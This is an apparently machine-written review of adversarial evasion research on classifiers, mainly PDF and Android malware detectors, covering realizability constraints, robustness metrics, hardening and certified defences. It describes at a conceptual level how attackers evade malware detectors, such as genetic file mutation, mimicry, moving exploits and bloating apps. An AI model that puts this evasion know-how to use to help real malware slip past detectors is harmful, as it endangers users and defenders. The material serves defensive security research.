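# Realizable adversarial evaluation for malware, text and network traffic

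## What makes an attack realizable, and how a robustness score can mislead

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as harmful or harmless files, abusive or acceptable comments, and hostile or ordinary network traffic. Machine-learning classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples, and anyone who wants to evade them has a reason to look for inputs they get wrong. An evasion attack is a change to an input, made after training has finished, that causes a wrong classification. A taxonomy of attacks on AI systems from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST (2025)) distinguishes evasion from poisoning, where the attacker interferes with the training data or the model before training ends.

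Research on evasion began mostly with images. Slightly changing the colour of some pixels still leaves an image, usually one that a person cannot tell from the original. Programs, sentences and traffic records are easier to break. A few changed bytes can stop a program from running, and one changed word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. An attack is realizable if it produces a real, valid object that still does what the attacker needs. Robustness tests often use a looser standard, so their scores count attacks that nobody could carry out or leave out attacks that somebody could.

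### Objects and the vectors computed from them

Most classifiers work on a vector of numbers $x = \varphi(z)$, which a feature mapping $\varphi$ computes from the object $z$. The set of real objects is called the problem space, and the set of vectors is called the feature space.

DREBIN, an Android malware detector published in 2014, converts each app into a vector of zeros and ones. For an app that secretly sends text messages to premium-rate numbers, each entry records whether the app contains a particular permission, web address, screen or string. In a competition that *DeepTrust* (2025) describes, the vector has 1,461,078 entries. A simple review classifier that counts words also converts its input into a vector. For the sentence "The food was bad, not good", the vector has a 1 for each of the six words and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary.

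An attacker who works in the feature space ignores the app and the sentence and looks for a better vector. Suppose the classifier gives each class $i$ a score $h_i(x)$ and picks the highest. For a target class $t$, say "harmless", Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, use the standard objective

$$f_t(x) = \max_{i \neq t} h_i(x) - h_t(x),$$

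which falls below zero when the target class wins. The attack seeks a change $\delta$ that makes $f_t(x+\delta)$ as low as possible while $\delta$ obeys a set of feature-space constraints $\Omega$. A common constraint is a perturbation budget, the largest change that the evaluation lets the attacker make: at most 20 altered features, for instance, or two replaced words. If the score varies smoothly with the features, its gradient shows which way to move.

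### Why a vector rarely leads back to an object

An attacker who has found a good vector still needs an object that produces it. This is usually called the inverse feature-mapping problem. A vector of word counts does not determine a sentence, because "The food was good, not bad" and "The food was bad, not good" have the same counts and opposite meanings. Many vectors also match no sentence, since no text contains the word "bad" 0.4 times. DREBIN's vector of zeros and ones records that an address appears somewhere in an app's code but not what the code does with it, so nobody could rebuild the app from the vector. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of malware detectors, attributes the problem to lossy feature extraction.

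How hard it is to turn a change in features back into a real input depends on the feature mapping $\varphi$. For images, and for text classifiers that represent words as points in a continuous space, $\varphi$ has no inverse but does have a gradient, which an attacker can use to trace a desired change back towards the input. For software, $\varphi$ usually has neither an inverse nor a gradient. Pierazzi and colleagues describe two ways to search for an attack without them. One starts with random mutations of the object and uses the classifier's responses to decide which to pursue. The other builds an approximate inverse, such as a store of code fragments with known effects on the features, and chooses among the fragments using the classifier's gradient with respect to the features.

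Sometimes a vector is impossible for reasons of plain arithmetic. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, give the case of a loan application, where the monthly instalment $I$ follows from the loan amount $L$, the interest rate $R$ and the number of payments $T$:

$$I = \frac{L\,R\,(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}.$$

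A loan's instalment depends on its amount, interest rate and term, so an attack that lowers only the instalment describes a loan that no bank could issue. *CaFA* (2025), which works on tabular data such as the features of phishing sites, distinguishes constraints on the values a single feature may take from constraints on how features relate. Many attacks enforce only the first kind. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) points out that this creates a high risk of completely unrealistic examples, because individually valid values can form an invalid combination.

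### Four conditions on a real change

Pierazzi and colleagues start from the object instead. The attacker applies a sequence of transformations $\mathbf{T}$ to $z$ to produce a new object $\mathbf{T}(z)$. The attack counts as realizable if it meets four conditions.

The first constraint is the set of available transformations, the edits that the attacker can make automatically. An attacker without a program's source code may be able to add code but not safely remove any. The second is preserved semantics, which means the new object must still do its job. Deleting the premium-rate app's message-sending code might well get it past the detector, but would also make the app harmless. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the formalization counts them as equivalent if they pass every test in an automated suite, which can miss differences that the tests don't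 cover.

The third condition, plausibility, requires that a person who inspects the object would accept it as genuine. Testing this often requires human judges. Pierazzi and colleagues cite a survey of developers for altered source code and a user study for altered text. The fourth condition is robustness to preprocessing. Before classification, defenders run filters that compress images, correct spelling or strip unused code. If a filter undoes the attacker's edit, the attack fails even if the edit would have fooled the classifier, so the formalization requires every expected filter to leave $\mathbf{T}(z)$ unchanged. The extended version of the paper, *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues, 2025), lists "absent artifacts" in place of this condition.

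The four conditions together form the problem-space constraints $\Gamma$. Writers on particular file types use shorter lists. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) requires that the file keep its format, still execute and remain malicious, which covers most of the first two conditions but leaves out the inspector and the filter. How much each condition matters also depends on the material. A machine can check much of a program's semantics by running it, while checking that the restaurant review has kept its meaning requires finding out whether readers still take it as a complaint.

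### Side-effect features

Suppose the attacker wants to switch on one feature of the app, a certain screen that harmless apps often contain. The app needs code that defines the screen and code that could open it, and both bring in further classes and strings, some of which the detector also records. The attacker wanted to change one entry in the row and has changed perhaps a dozen. Side-effect features are the features that change only because the altered object had to be kept valid. Pierazzi and colleagues write them as a vector $\eta$, so that the attack in the problem space becomes

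$$\min_{\mathbf{T}} \; f_t(\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z))) = f_t(x + \delta^* + \eta) \quad \text{subject to } \mathbf{T}(z) \models \Gamma,$$

where $\delta^*$ is the change that the feature-space attack asked for and the symbol $\models$ means "satisfies".

They compare this to projection in numerical optimization. The gradient leads to an ideal point outside the region of possible objects, and the attacker has to move from there to a point inside it. This move can change the score in either direction, pushing the object deeper into the harmless class or back into the malicious one. The same fragment of code can also have different side effects in different host programs. If the feature-space attack has already reached the best score that $\Omega$ permits, side effects cannot improve it for the attacker. If the attack barely crossed the boundary, side effects could push it further past or back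 across, which gives attackers a reason to aim well past the boundary.

Images have no side effects in this sense, because an attacker can change one pixel without changing its neighbours. Pierazzi and colleagues also set $\eta = 0$ for the text attack in their comparison, but $\eta$ is not zero for their own attack on Android apps.

### A necessary condition and a sufficient one

Two theorems connect the spaces. The first gives a necessary condition. A valid sequence of transformations can make the classifier assign $z$ to class $t$ only if a feature-space attack under $\Omega$ also succeeds:

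$$\exists\, \delta \models \Omega : \; f_t(x+\delta) < 0.$$

To prove this, suppose some valid sequence succeeds. The changes its steps make to the feature vector, including side effects, add up to a total change $\delta^\dagger$. By assumption, $\Gamma$ determines $\Omega$, meaning that the feature-space constraints permit whatever the problem space permits. So $\delta^\dagger$ obeys $\Omega$ and is a successful feature-space attack. Therefore, if no feature-space attack exists, no real attack exists either.

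The second theorem gives a sufficient condition. A real attack exists if a feature-space attack exists and, in addition, the attacker can produce every permitted change exactly, with nothing left over:

$$\forall\, \delta \models \Omega \;\; \exists\, \mathbf{T} : \; \mathbf{T}(z) \models \Gamma \;\text{ and }\; \varphi(\mathbf{T}(z)) = x + \delta.$$

In the proof, the attacker changes the features one at a time until the vector matches. The condition is stronger than needed to show that an attack exists, since one reachable vector on the wrong side of the boundary would be enough. Pierazzi and colleagues require every vector to be reachable because the attacker may not know in advance which transformation leads to the useful one. Pixel values come close to meeting the condition. Software does not, but a corollary lets the attacker limit the search to features that can be set exactly.

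The first theorem depends entirely on the link between $\Gamma$ and $\Omega$, but evaluators often choose $\Omega$ by picking a round number rather than deriving it from $\Gamma$.

### Two ways for a score to be wrong

Let $R$ be the set of feature vectors that an attacker can reach from $z$ by valid changes, $A$ the set that the evaluation searches, and $E$ the set that the classifier gets wrong. A realizable attack exists when $R$ and $E$ overlap. If the search is exact, meaning that it never misses an error in $A$, the evaluation records a successful attack when $A$ and $E$ overlap. The usual summary is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right under attack.

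If $A$ contains all of $R$, the evaluation finds every error that a real attacker could, and perhaps others. Measured robust accuracy is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy against realizable attacks. A high score is evidence of robustness, but a low score is inconclusive, because the errors may all lie at vectors that no object has. Treating the low score as the real figure is a deflated robustness claim, one that puts robustness below its level against realizable attacks.

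If $A$ leaves out part of $R$, the guarantee no longer holds. The omitted part may contain errors, in which case the evaluation can count an input as safe even though a real attacker can get it past the model. This inflates the robustness claim above what realizable attacks would show.

The small budget can exclude attacks that work. In image research, a tight limit on $\delta$ stands in for preserved semantics, because too large a change might turn the picture into a picture of something else. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) contrasts that assumption with malware, which an attacker can bloat with useless sections or system calls. The program still runs, and users don't inspect its features. $\Gamma$ doesn't require a real change to touch fewer than 20 features, and the side effects of a single intended edit can push it over the limit. Once real changes exceed the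 budget, $\Gamma$ no longer determines $\Omega$ and the first theorem does not apply. An evaluator can then search the entire budget and find no attack even though a working one exists outside it. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude from their Android experiments that budgets of this kind had led to overestimates of one hardened detector's robustness.

The competition that *DeepTrust* describes still uses budgets. One track alters feature vectors directly and measures detection at 25, 50 and 100 changed features, and the result at 100 decides the winner. A second track attacks real apps, so its attacks are realizable and impossible vectors are ruled out. But it also permits at most 100 altered features, so its $A$ may still leave out part of $R$.

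The table gives invented counts for 100 malware samples, all of which the detector catches when nobody attacks. The search in each row is exact.

| Invented evaluation | Samples evading in the test | Samples evading as working files | Measured robust accuracy | Real robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any feature may change freely | 90 | 35 | 10% | 65% |
| At most 10 features may change | 20 | 70 | 80% | 30% |
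| At most 40 features may change | 40 | 40 | 60% | 60% |

In the first row, $A$ contains $R$. The 35 samples that evade as working files are all among the 90, and the other 55 evade only as vectors that no file produces. The ten samples that survived the test are therefore also safe from real attacks, and the claim is 55 points too low. In the second row, the attackers add large blocks of ordinary code, which changes far more than ten features, and the claim is 50 points too high.

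The total in the last row is correct only by luck. Suppose 15 of its 40 successes correspond to working files and 25 do not, while another 25 samples evade detection through changes beyond the budget. The 25 false successes offset the 25 missed ones, so the total is still 40. These errors might not cancel with another detector, so a budget that gives the correct total for one detector may not for the next.

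All of this assumed an exact search, but few are. Simonetto and colleagues tested a neural network that detects botnet traffic (traffic from hijacked computers under one operator's control). They used projected gradient descent, a standard attack from image research that repeatedly steps along the gradient while keeping the total change within a set limit. The attack misled the network on every sample, but none of the resulting vectors satisfied the rules that the traffic features must follow. When a solver moved each vector to a nearby point that did satisfy them, the network classified all of the vectors correctly. An evaluator who stopped there could have reported perfect robustness. But a genetic search that included the rules among its objectives from the start found valid vectors that misled the network for every sample.

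Discarding or repairing invalid results therefore does not turn a search of $A$ into a search of $R$. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that as many as 80.3% of the examples from one attack on traffic classifiers were invalid, and that imposing the rules cut measured vulnerability by 52.49% to 99.84% for most attacks. This is strong evidence that the unfiltered scores exaggerated what those attacks could do, but much weaker evidence about an attack designed to satisfy the rules. Even the genetic search only produced feature vectors that satisfy a written list of rules. Such vectors are much closer to real traffic than arbitrary ones, but they were not tested by sending actual packets.

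### Counting successes

The raw success rate is the share of attempted inputs whose altered versions are misclassified. The valid success rate is the share whose altered versions are both misclassified and valid. In the botnet test, the gradient attack had a raw rate of 100% and a valid rate of zero, where "valid" means that the altered input follows the listed rules.

Papers often report a raw success rate and, separately, the share of altered inputs that were valid. Multiplying the two gives the valid success rate only if validity and misclassification are independent. They are probably related, because the more an attack distorts an input, the more likely it is both to mislead the classifier and to break the object. Suppose 60 of 100 altered files evade the classifier and 50 of the 100 still run. Multiplying the rates gives 30 files that do both, but the true count could be anywhere from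 10 to 50.

Simonetto and colleagues report how often an attack's outputs obey the rules, how often they are misclassified, and how often they do both, so readers can check the error from multiplying the first two rates. An older attack on a random-forest botnet detector (a classifier that combines many decision trees) produced rule-abiding vectors for 79.36% of the samples and misclassified ones for 13.02%. The product is about 10.3%, but the measured overlap was zero. For a phishing-address detector, the same attack reached 84.23% and 11.25%, whose product of 9.5% is close to the measured 8.50%. The two rates alone therefore don't show whether their product is a good estimate.

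Multiplying the success rate by the validity rate can also mislead when an attack tries many candidates for each input. Against a Windows malware classifier, the genetic search found a candidate that followed the rules for every sample and a candidate that misled the classifier for every sample, but it found a single candidate that did both for only 39.30% of samples. Multiplying the two rates would have given 100%. Averaging the rates over several attacks before multiplying adds another distortion. If one attack has 90% success and 10% validity, and another has 10% success and 90% validity, each has a product of 9%, but both averages are 50%, and their product is 25%.

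A success rate also depends on its denominator. *Q-MALDetect* (2026), a study of detectors that convert malware into images, reports success in the feature space separately from success among altered files that still execute. If 20 of 100 altered files run and 15 of those evade detection, the success rate conditional on running is 75%, but the valid success rate over all 100 is 15%. The conditional rate measures how well the detector handles the working files that an attack produces, while the valid success rate measures how often an attempt succeeds.

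### Access, training and proof

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the classifier, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. NIST justifies white-box tests as a check against the worst case and calls black-box attacks the most practical. Gray-box attacks fall between the two, and for these NIST singles out knowledge of the feature representation as important in fields such as cybersecurity, finance and healthcare, where feature extraction comes before learning. Access mostly affects how the attacker searches for a change that works. The valid changes to a file are the same whether or not the attacker has read the detector's code, so a failed black-box attack may mean only that the attacker ran out of queries before finding a point in $R$ that would have worked.

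The set $A$ matters to defences as much as to tests. Adversarial training trains a classifier on attacked inputs so that it learns to classify them correctly. *REPLICANT* counts it among the few defences with a consistent experimental record. For a classifier with parameters $\theta$, training inputs $x_i$, labels $y_i$ and a loss $L$ that grows with the size of the error, it solves

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{x' \in A(x_i)} L(\theta; x', y_i).$$

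The inner step searches for the worst vector in $A$, and the outer step adjusts the classifier to handle it. The definition of $A$ therefore determines which attacks the classifier is trained against.

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change within a stated set alters the classification. The proof covers every point in the set, including those that no attack has tried, so it doesn't depend on how well an attack searches. However, a certificate for changes of up to ten features doesn't cover a change to eleven, and a certificate protects against all real attacks only if $A$ contains $R$. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* therefore ties the guarantee to the structure of malware instead of to a small distance. It uses monotonic detectors, whose malice score never falls when a feature value rises, and it proves that any robust detector can be decomposed into a feature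 mapping followed by a monotonic detector. Attackers who can only raise those features cannot lower the score, however much they add. Monotonicity alone gives no guarantee if they can also lower a feature by removing or disguising what it measures.

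## PDF malware detectors tested with altered feature values and with rewritten files

PDF malware allows a direct comparison between attacks on feature vectors and attacks on files. Evaluators can use software to take a PDF apart, rearrange it and reassemble it, then open the result on an isolated computer to check whether it is still harmful. They can therefore train a detector against feature vectors that may not correspond to any real file, attack it with working files, and measure how much the training helped.

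### How a PDF is built, and what the detectors record

A PDF has four parts. The header gives the format version. The body holds the content as numbered objects, such as pages, images and scripts. A cross-reference table lists where each object begins, and the trailer points to that table and to the root object, where a PDF reader starts. Objects refer to one another, and keeping only the shortest route from the root to each object turns these references into a tree. The names along the route make up the object's structural path. For instance, /Pages leads to the pages, and /OpenAction/JS leads to a script that runs when someone opens the document. Malicious PDFs often use such a script to exploit a flaw in the PDF reader.

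SL2013, a detector from 2013, uses only this structure. It checks a file for 6,087 common paths and records each as present (1) or absent (0). Its successor, Hidost, merges paths with the same or similar meaning, which leaves 961 features in its latest version. PDFRate instead uses metadata and content, including the file size, the author's name, the creation date, and the counts and positions of particular keywords. Its documentation describes only 135 of its 202 features, so researchers usually attack Mimicus, an open-source imitation that uses those 135.

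### Evolving a file until it passes

SL2013's designers had reported strong resistance to evasion. Out of 5,000 malicious files, it missed 28 without an attack and 30 under what they called the "strongest conceivable mimicry attack". Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, argued that earlier studies had underestimated attackers, for example by assuming that they could only add content because deleting anything would probably break the malware. (They call the detector Hidost, but its 6,087 paths are those of SL2013.)

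EvadeML uses a genetic search to find malicious PDFs that evade a detector. The attacker can submit files to the detector and read the scores, but has no access to its internals. Starting from a malicious PDF that the detector catches, the tool creates variants by randomly deleting, inserting and swapping objects, taking new material from harmless documents. The detector scores each variant, and a sandbox, an isolated machine, opens the file and records its behaviour. The search ends when a variant scores as benign and still behaves maliciously. Otherwise, the tool keeps the most promising variants for the next generation, replaces any that no longer behave maliciously with other variants or the original file, and resumes the random editing. It also saves effective sequences of edits and tries them on other files.

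Xu and colleagues reported working evasive variants for all 500 of their malicious files, against both Mimicus and SL2013. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, later found that a bug in EvadeML had made it evaluate SL2013 on the wrong feature vectors. With the bug fixed, the attack succeeded on 84 of 100 test files, a robust accuracy of 16%. Xu and colleagues had also selected their 500 files from a pool of 10,980, and all of them showed behaviour that the sandbox could reliably recognise.

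If the sandbox judges correctly, every EvadeML success is a real attack, so the test cannot understate a detector's robustness, but it can overstate it by missing evasions. Xu and colleagues also caution that a detector that withstands EvadeML may still be open to evasions the tool did not find.

### Hardening on vectors, testing on files

Tong and colleagues wanted to know whether a detector hardened against a feature-space attack would also withstand EvadeML. Their feature-space attacker starts from the vector $x_M$ of a malicious file and looks for a vector $x$ that minimizes

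$$Q(x) = f(x) + \lambda \sum_i (x_i - x_{M,i})^2,$$

where $f$ is the detector's malice score and $\lambda$ sets the price of each change. The search picks features at random and changes them one at a time until no single change improves the result, then repeats from other starting points.

Each round of hardening runs the attack against the current detector, adds the vectors the attack finds to the training data as malicious examples, and retrains the detector. Hardening stops after a set number of rounds or when the attack finds nothing new. For comparison, Tong and colleagues hardened another copy of each detector in the same way but with EvadeML as the attack. They then ran EvadeML against every version, using 100 malicious files held out of training. They used Mimicus to test two forms of PDFRate, one with its usual numerical features and one with binary features that record only whether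 each value is zero.

The table gives robust accuracy against EvadeML. The column with conserved features fixed shows a refinement that restricts the feature-space attacker.

| Detector | Before hardening | Hardened on feature vectors | Same, with conserved features fixed | Hardened on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (structure) | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost (structure) | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
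| PDFRate, numerical (content) | 2% | 100% | not defined | 96% |
| PDFRate, binary (content) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% (no retraining needed) |

Feature-space hardening helped the structural detectors, but 38 of the 100 files could still evade SL2013 and 30 could still evade Hidost. Training on EvadeML cut those numbers to 4 and 2. For numerical PDFRate, training on the feature-space attack worked slightly better than training on EvadeML. Binary PDFRate needed no hardening, which surprised Tong and colleagues. This is possibly because adding objects easily shifts a count, while a yes-or-no feature changes only when the first item of its kind is added or the last one is removed.

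Hardening on feature vectors also made the detectors less accurate on ordinary files. Hidost caught noticeably fewer malicious files at false-positive rates below 1%, as did numerical PDFRate below about 1.5%. These low rates matter in practice because most files a scanner checks are harmless. The versions hardened on EvadeML stayed about as accurate as the originals.

### Features that the malware needs

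The unrestricted attacker can switch off /OpenAction/JS and keep the label "malicious", although the same change to a real file might remove the attack. Some of the hardening examples may therefore have represented harmless documents. To address this, Tong and colleagues identified conserved features, which an attacker cannot change in isolation without destroying the malicious function.

The procedure identifies conserved paths by running modified files rather than by using statistics. For each structural path in a malicious PDF, it deletes the object at that path, rebuilds the file and runs it in the sandbox. If the malicious behaviour survives, the path is not conserved. For each remaining path, the procedure substitutes an object from a harmless file and tests again, keeping the path only if this also stops the attack. Results differ between malicious files, so a final step combines them.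 It discards a path, along with any paths that depend on it, if the files that did not need it outnumber those that did by at least three to one.

This left eight conserved features for SL2013, seven for Hidost and four for binary PDFRate. Most of the structural ones concern JavaScript, but one is /Pages, which harmless documents also have. Ordinary statistical selection picks features that separate malicious files from harmless ones, so it tends to miss features like /Pages and to favour signs of carelessness, such as a missing author name, that an attacker can easily correct. When Tong and colleagues used a statistical method to choose eight features for SL2013, only three of them were conserved features. The selection did not include all eight conserved features until it was expanded to 510.

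A version of SL2013 that used only the conserved features withstood every EvadeML attack but was a poor detector. With its false-positive rate set at about 4%, it missed 11% of ordinary malicious files. The better use for these features was in training. The detector kept its full feature set, and the feature-space attacker had to leave the conserved set $S$ alone:

$$x_i = x_{M,i} \quad \text{for all } i \in S.$$

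With this constraint, robust accuracy rose from 62% to 87% for SL2013 and from 70% to 100% for Hidost. Both detectors, and binary PDFRate, also performed better on ordinary files than after unrestricted hardening. But fixing only the features related to JavaScript, as an expert might, raised SL2013's robust accuracy to 100% and lowered Hidost's to 53%, worse than fixing none.

The test was not entirely independent of the training, because the search for conserved features used the same sandbox as EvadeML and made similar edits. Fixing the conserved features in $S$ removes many impossible vectors from $A$, but it can also exclude real attacks in $R$. An attacker cannot change a conserved feature by itself, but moving a script elsewhere in the document changes several features at once and may leave the script working. The pooling rule can also keep a feature in $S$ that most of the malicious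 files do not need.

### Attacks that were absent from training

Tong and colleagues then tried five other attacks on the hardened detectors. Mimicry adds content to a malicious file to make it resemble a chosen harmless one. Mimicry+, a stronger version, imitates the files the detector scores as most benign. Reverse mimicry puts a malicious script inside a harmless document. MalGAN uses a neural network to choose which features to add. A custom attack disguises keywords with an encoding that Mimicus does not recognize.

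The detectors hardened on EvadeML did badly against other attacks. Mimicry+ evaded numerical PDFRate on most files, and the custom attack cut its robust accuracy to 30%. MalGAN reduced most of these detectors to 0%, and reverse mimicry also defeated most of them. The detectors hardened on feature vectors did much better. Both forms of PDFRate withstood Mimicry+, and all three binary detectors scored 100% against MalGAN when conserved features were fixed.

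The custom attack was a harder test because it targeted the conserved features. A version of PDFRate that used only those features caught none of the files. The full binary detector, hardened with those features held fixed, still caught 98%, so it must have learned to use other evidence as well. Retraining may not be able to fix the weakness that reverse mimicry exposed, because the attack can place a script at a path that SL2013 and Hidost don't record, which leaves no feature for training to adjust. The hardened Hidost still did nearly 20% better against this attack than a version limited to conserved features.

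These results count against the rule that realistic training examples are always better. EvadeML produced only working malware, all of it inside $R$, yet the detectors trained on its examples learned mainly to resist EvadeML. Those examples came from one search method and only 40 starting files, and each search could stop once it found a file that evaded the detector. The feature-space procedure attacked every malicious file in the training set and kept searching for a lower score after crossing the decision boundary. It probably covered far more of the region where working malware evades detection, along with many combinations of feature values that no file could have.

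But the two training sets differed in size and variety as well as realism, and Tong and colleagues did not test a detector trained on several realizable attacks together. Their results show that realism is not enough, but they do not show that impossible examples are useful in themselves. The gains from fixing conserved features suggest the opposite, because removing some of the impossible examples helped as long as the remaining ones still covered a wide enough range. MalGAN's scores are also weaker evidence than they appear, because its outputs were altered feature vectors that nobody turned into PDFs. Researchers later compared training on realistic and unrealistic examples across three domains.

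### Guarantees for whole branches of the document

Any hardening that relies on examples leaves open what a different attack might find. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, looked for guarantees instead, using a neural network with Hidost's kind of features. They needed a measure of change that suits documents. Editing the metadata branch of the tree alters at most four of their features, while editing the pages branch can alter 1,195, so a limit on the number of features would treat similar edits very differently. They therefore count how many branches directly below the root differ between two files, whatever the size of those branches. If $d$ is this distance, the permitted set is

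$$D_k(x) = \{\tilde{x} : d(x,\tilde{x}) \le k\},$$

and a certificate covers every vector in it. Chen and colleagues certify insertions and deletions separately. Their features cover 42 branches, and inserting content under the pages branch alone allows up to $2^{1195}$ different vectors.

No attack could try every permitted change, so the proof gives each changeable feature a range from zero to one and calculates bounds on the network's output over the whole range. If the file counts as malicious even at the worst bound, no permitted change can evade the network. Training adds the loss at the worst bound to the ordinary loss. The permitted changes include deletions that would disable the malware, so within the chosen distance the proof covers more changes than real attackers can use.

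An ordinary network was guaranteed to detect 90.25% of malicious test files after any deletion from one branch, but it had no such guarantee for any file after insertions into one branch. Training against both kinds of change raised the guaranteed detection rate to 99.68% for deletions and 91.86% for insertions, but it also raised the false positive rate from 0.07% to 0.56%. The retrained network still had no guarantee against insertions across all 42 branches. Adding these insertions to the training raised the guaranteed detection rate for them to 88.99% and the false positive rate to 1.89%.

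On 84.6% of files, a network trained with conventional adversarial training withstood a gradient attack that could insert only one branch, but verification did not prove the network robust to such insertions on any file.

Chen and colleagues also removed the distance limit and ran a gradient attack on 13 neural networks. Average robust accuracy fell to 0.62%. They then rebuilt PDFs from 495 of the evasive vectors, adding or deleting an object for each changed feature. When they extracted the features again, average robust accuracy was 35.23%, because many of the rebuilt files no longer matched the evasive vectors. It rose to 94.25% when they counted only files that the sandbox still found malicious. For the ordinary network, robust accuracy went from 0% to 98.78%.

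An improved version of EvadeML evaded the ordinary network with working malware on all 495 files, using at most two edits per file. As with the botnet detector, a gradient attack's failure to produce valid results was a poor guide to how well a search that kept the files working would do. Each successful variant changed at least 49 features, so a limit of 40 would have excluded them all.

Certified training made this attack harder but did not stop it. The network trained for insertions and deletions in single branches was also evaded on every file, although the attacker needed up to 43 edits and 475 changed features, compared with 2 and 133 for the ordinary network. The network trained against insertions everywhere did better, still detecting 44% of the files when an attack designed for it stalled after three weeks. That attack moved the exploit and spread edits across branches. Chen and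 colleagues attribute the stall to the search settling too early, so a better search might evade detection on more files.

Moving the exploit worked particularly well against monotonic detectors, which additions alone cannot evade. A mathematical search had already found a feature vector that evaded detection for every malicious test file, but none of the PDFs rebuilt from those vectors was still malicious because the search had deleted the exploit. Moving the exploit instead kept the malware working. For the monotonic detector that Chen and colleagues tested most closely, a single move cut robust accuracy to 29.7%, and combining moves with deletions cut it to zero after at most ten feature changes. Training with conserved features held fixed can also leave out this kind of change, though Chen and colleagues did not test it on the detectors from the conserved-features study.

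### The hardened detectors on newer files

In *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the released models from both hardening studies on a newer collection of about 21,000 malicious and 24,000 harmless PDFs. The models still caught about 97% of the malware, but they flagged more harmless files. The false positive rate rose from 1.89% on the older collection to 25.28% for the version of the certified network trained against insertions everywhere, and from 4.96% to 12.59% for the detector trained with conserved features. Harmless PDFs had changed more than malicious ones. A detector that flags a quarter of harmless files would be hard to use, even if it resists evasion well.

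Against reverse mimicry, both models still classified just over half of the files correctly. Liu and colleagues also used gradients to flip feature values directly, which reduced the certified network's robust accuracy to zero. The tests with rebuilt PDFs had already shown that zero accuracy under such changes is weak evidence of how a detector performs on working files.

Liu and colleagues propose a different detector, which uses a language model to represent each object and a second network to analyse the references between objects. Its best version caught every reverse-mimicry file, with a false-positive rate of 0.07% on the older collection. The language model in that version was trained on both the older and newer collections, without labels. When the language model was trained only on the older files, the detector caught 42% of the reverse-mimicry files, fewer than either hardened model.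 They did not run EvadeML, so the 100% detection rate comes from a single realizable attack, which uses no feedback from the detector.

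## Android malware: the Sec-SVM defence and the apps that evaded it

Evaluators can check altered PDF malware by opening the file in a sandbox and watching for the exploit. Android apps are harder to check because their malicious code may run only in the background or after someone has used several screens. At first, researchers who attacked Android detectors altered feature vectors without building apps. Later they built the apps but tested them only lightly. Both practices shaped the evidence on Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN.

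### How DREBIN scores an app

An Android app is a compressed archive. DREBIN reads the app's compiled code and its manifest, which lists the app's screens and background services, the permissions it requests and the hardware it uses. DREBIN does not run the app, so it is light enough to work on the phone itself.

It sorts what it finds into eight groups of text strings. Four come from the manifest and cover hardware, requested permissions, components such as screens and services, and the events those components respond to. The other four come from the code and cover calls to restricted system functions, the permissions the code actually uses, calls that can reach sensitive data, and network addresses. Each distinct string is one feature in the app's vector of zeros and ones.

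The classifier is a linear support vector machine (SVM). It gives every feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features that are present:

$$f(x) = w^\top x + b.$$

An app counts as malware if the score is zero or higher. Features typical of malware tend to get positive weights, and features typical of harmless apps negative ones. Training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that solve

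$$\min_{w,b}\; \tfrac{1}{2} w^\top w + C \sum_{i} \max\bigl(0,\, 1 - y_i f(x_i)\bigr),$$

where $y_i$ is $+1$ for malware and $-1$ for a harmless app. The first term keeps the weights small. The second penalizes training apps that fall on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and $C$ sets the balance between the two.

In theory, a white-box attacker can easily evade such a detector by ranking the features by the size of their weights and flipping the most useful ones first. A few flips are enough if a few features carry most of the weight.

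### Spreading the weight

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, set out to make each flip worth less. Their Sec-SVM solves the same training problem with a floor and a ceiling on every weight:

$$w_k^{\text{lb}} \le w_k \le w_k^{\text{ub}} \quad \text{for every feature } k.$$

If no weight is larger than $m$ in absolute value, then changing $K$ features lowers the score by at most $Km$. An attacker whose app scores $s$ must therefore change at least $s/m$ features. In the experiments, the largest weight averaged about 2.5 for DREBIN and 0.5 for Sec-SVM. If a hypothetical app scored 3 under both detectors, two changes could be enough to evade DREBIN, but evading Sec-SVM would take at least seven.

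The limits force the detector to rely on many weak clues instead of a few strong ones, which can reduce accuracy. Demontis and colleagues chose the limits by trying several values and scoring each on ordinary accuracy and resistance to a simulated attack. Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected only slightly less malware than DREBIN.

Demontis and colleagues tested both detectors on 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious apps, keeping the 10,000 most informative of more than a million features. They measured how detection fell as the number of altered features grew, rather than setting a single perturbation budget, and held the false-positive rate at 1%. Against a white-box attacker, DREBIN's detection rate dropped to 60% after two changes, while Sec-SVM's fell that far only after fifteen. They describe this as an improvement of about ten times, although these figures give a factor of 7.5.

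These attacks changed feature vectors and produced no apps. The simulated attacker could switch on any feature and, in the stronger version, switch off features of the code, always without side effects. Only a separate test used real altered apps, about 1,500 malware samples that a commercial obfuscation tool had disguised in seven ways. Detection stayed at 90% or above, but the tool was designed to protect legitimate software from copying, not to evade any of the detectors.

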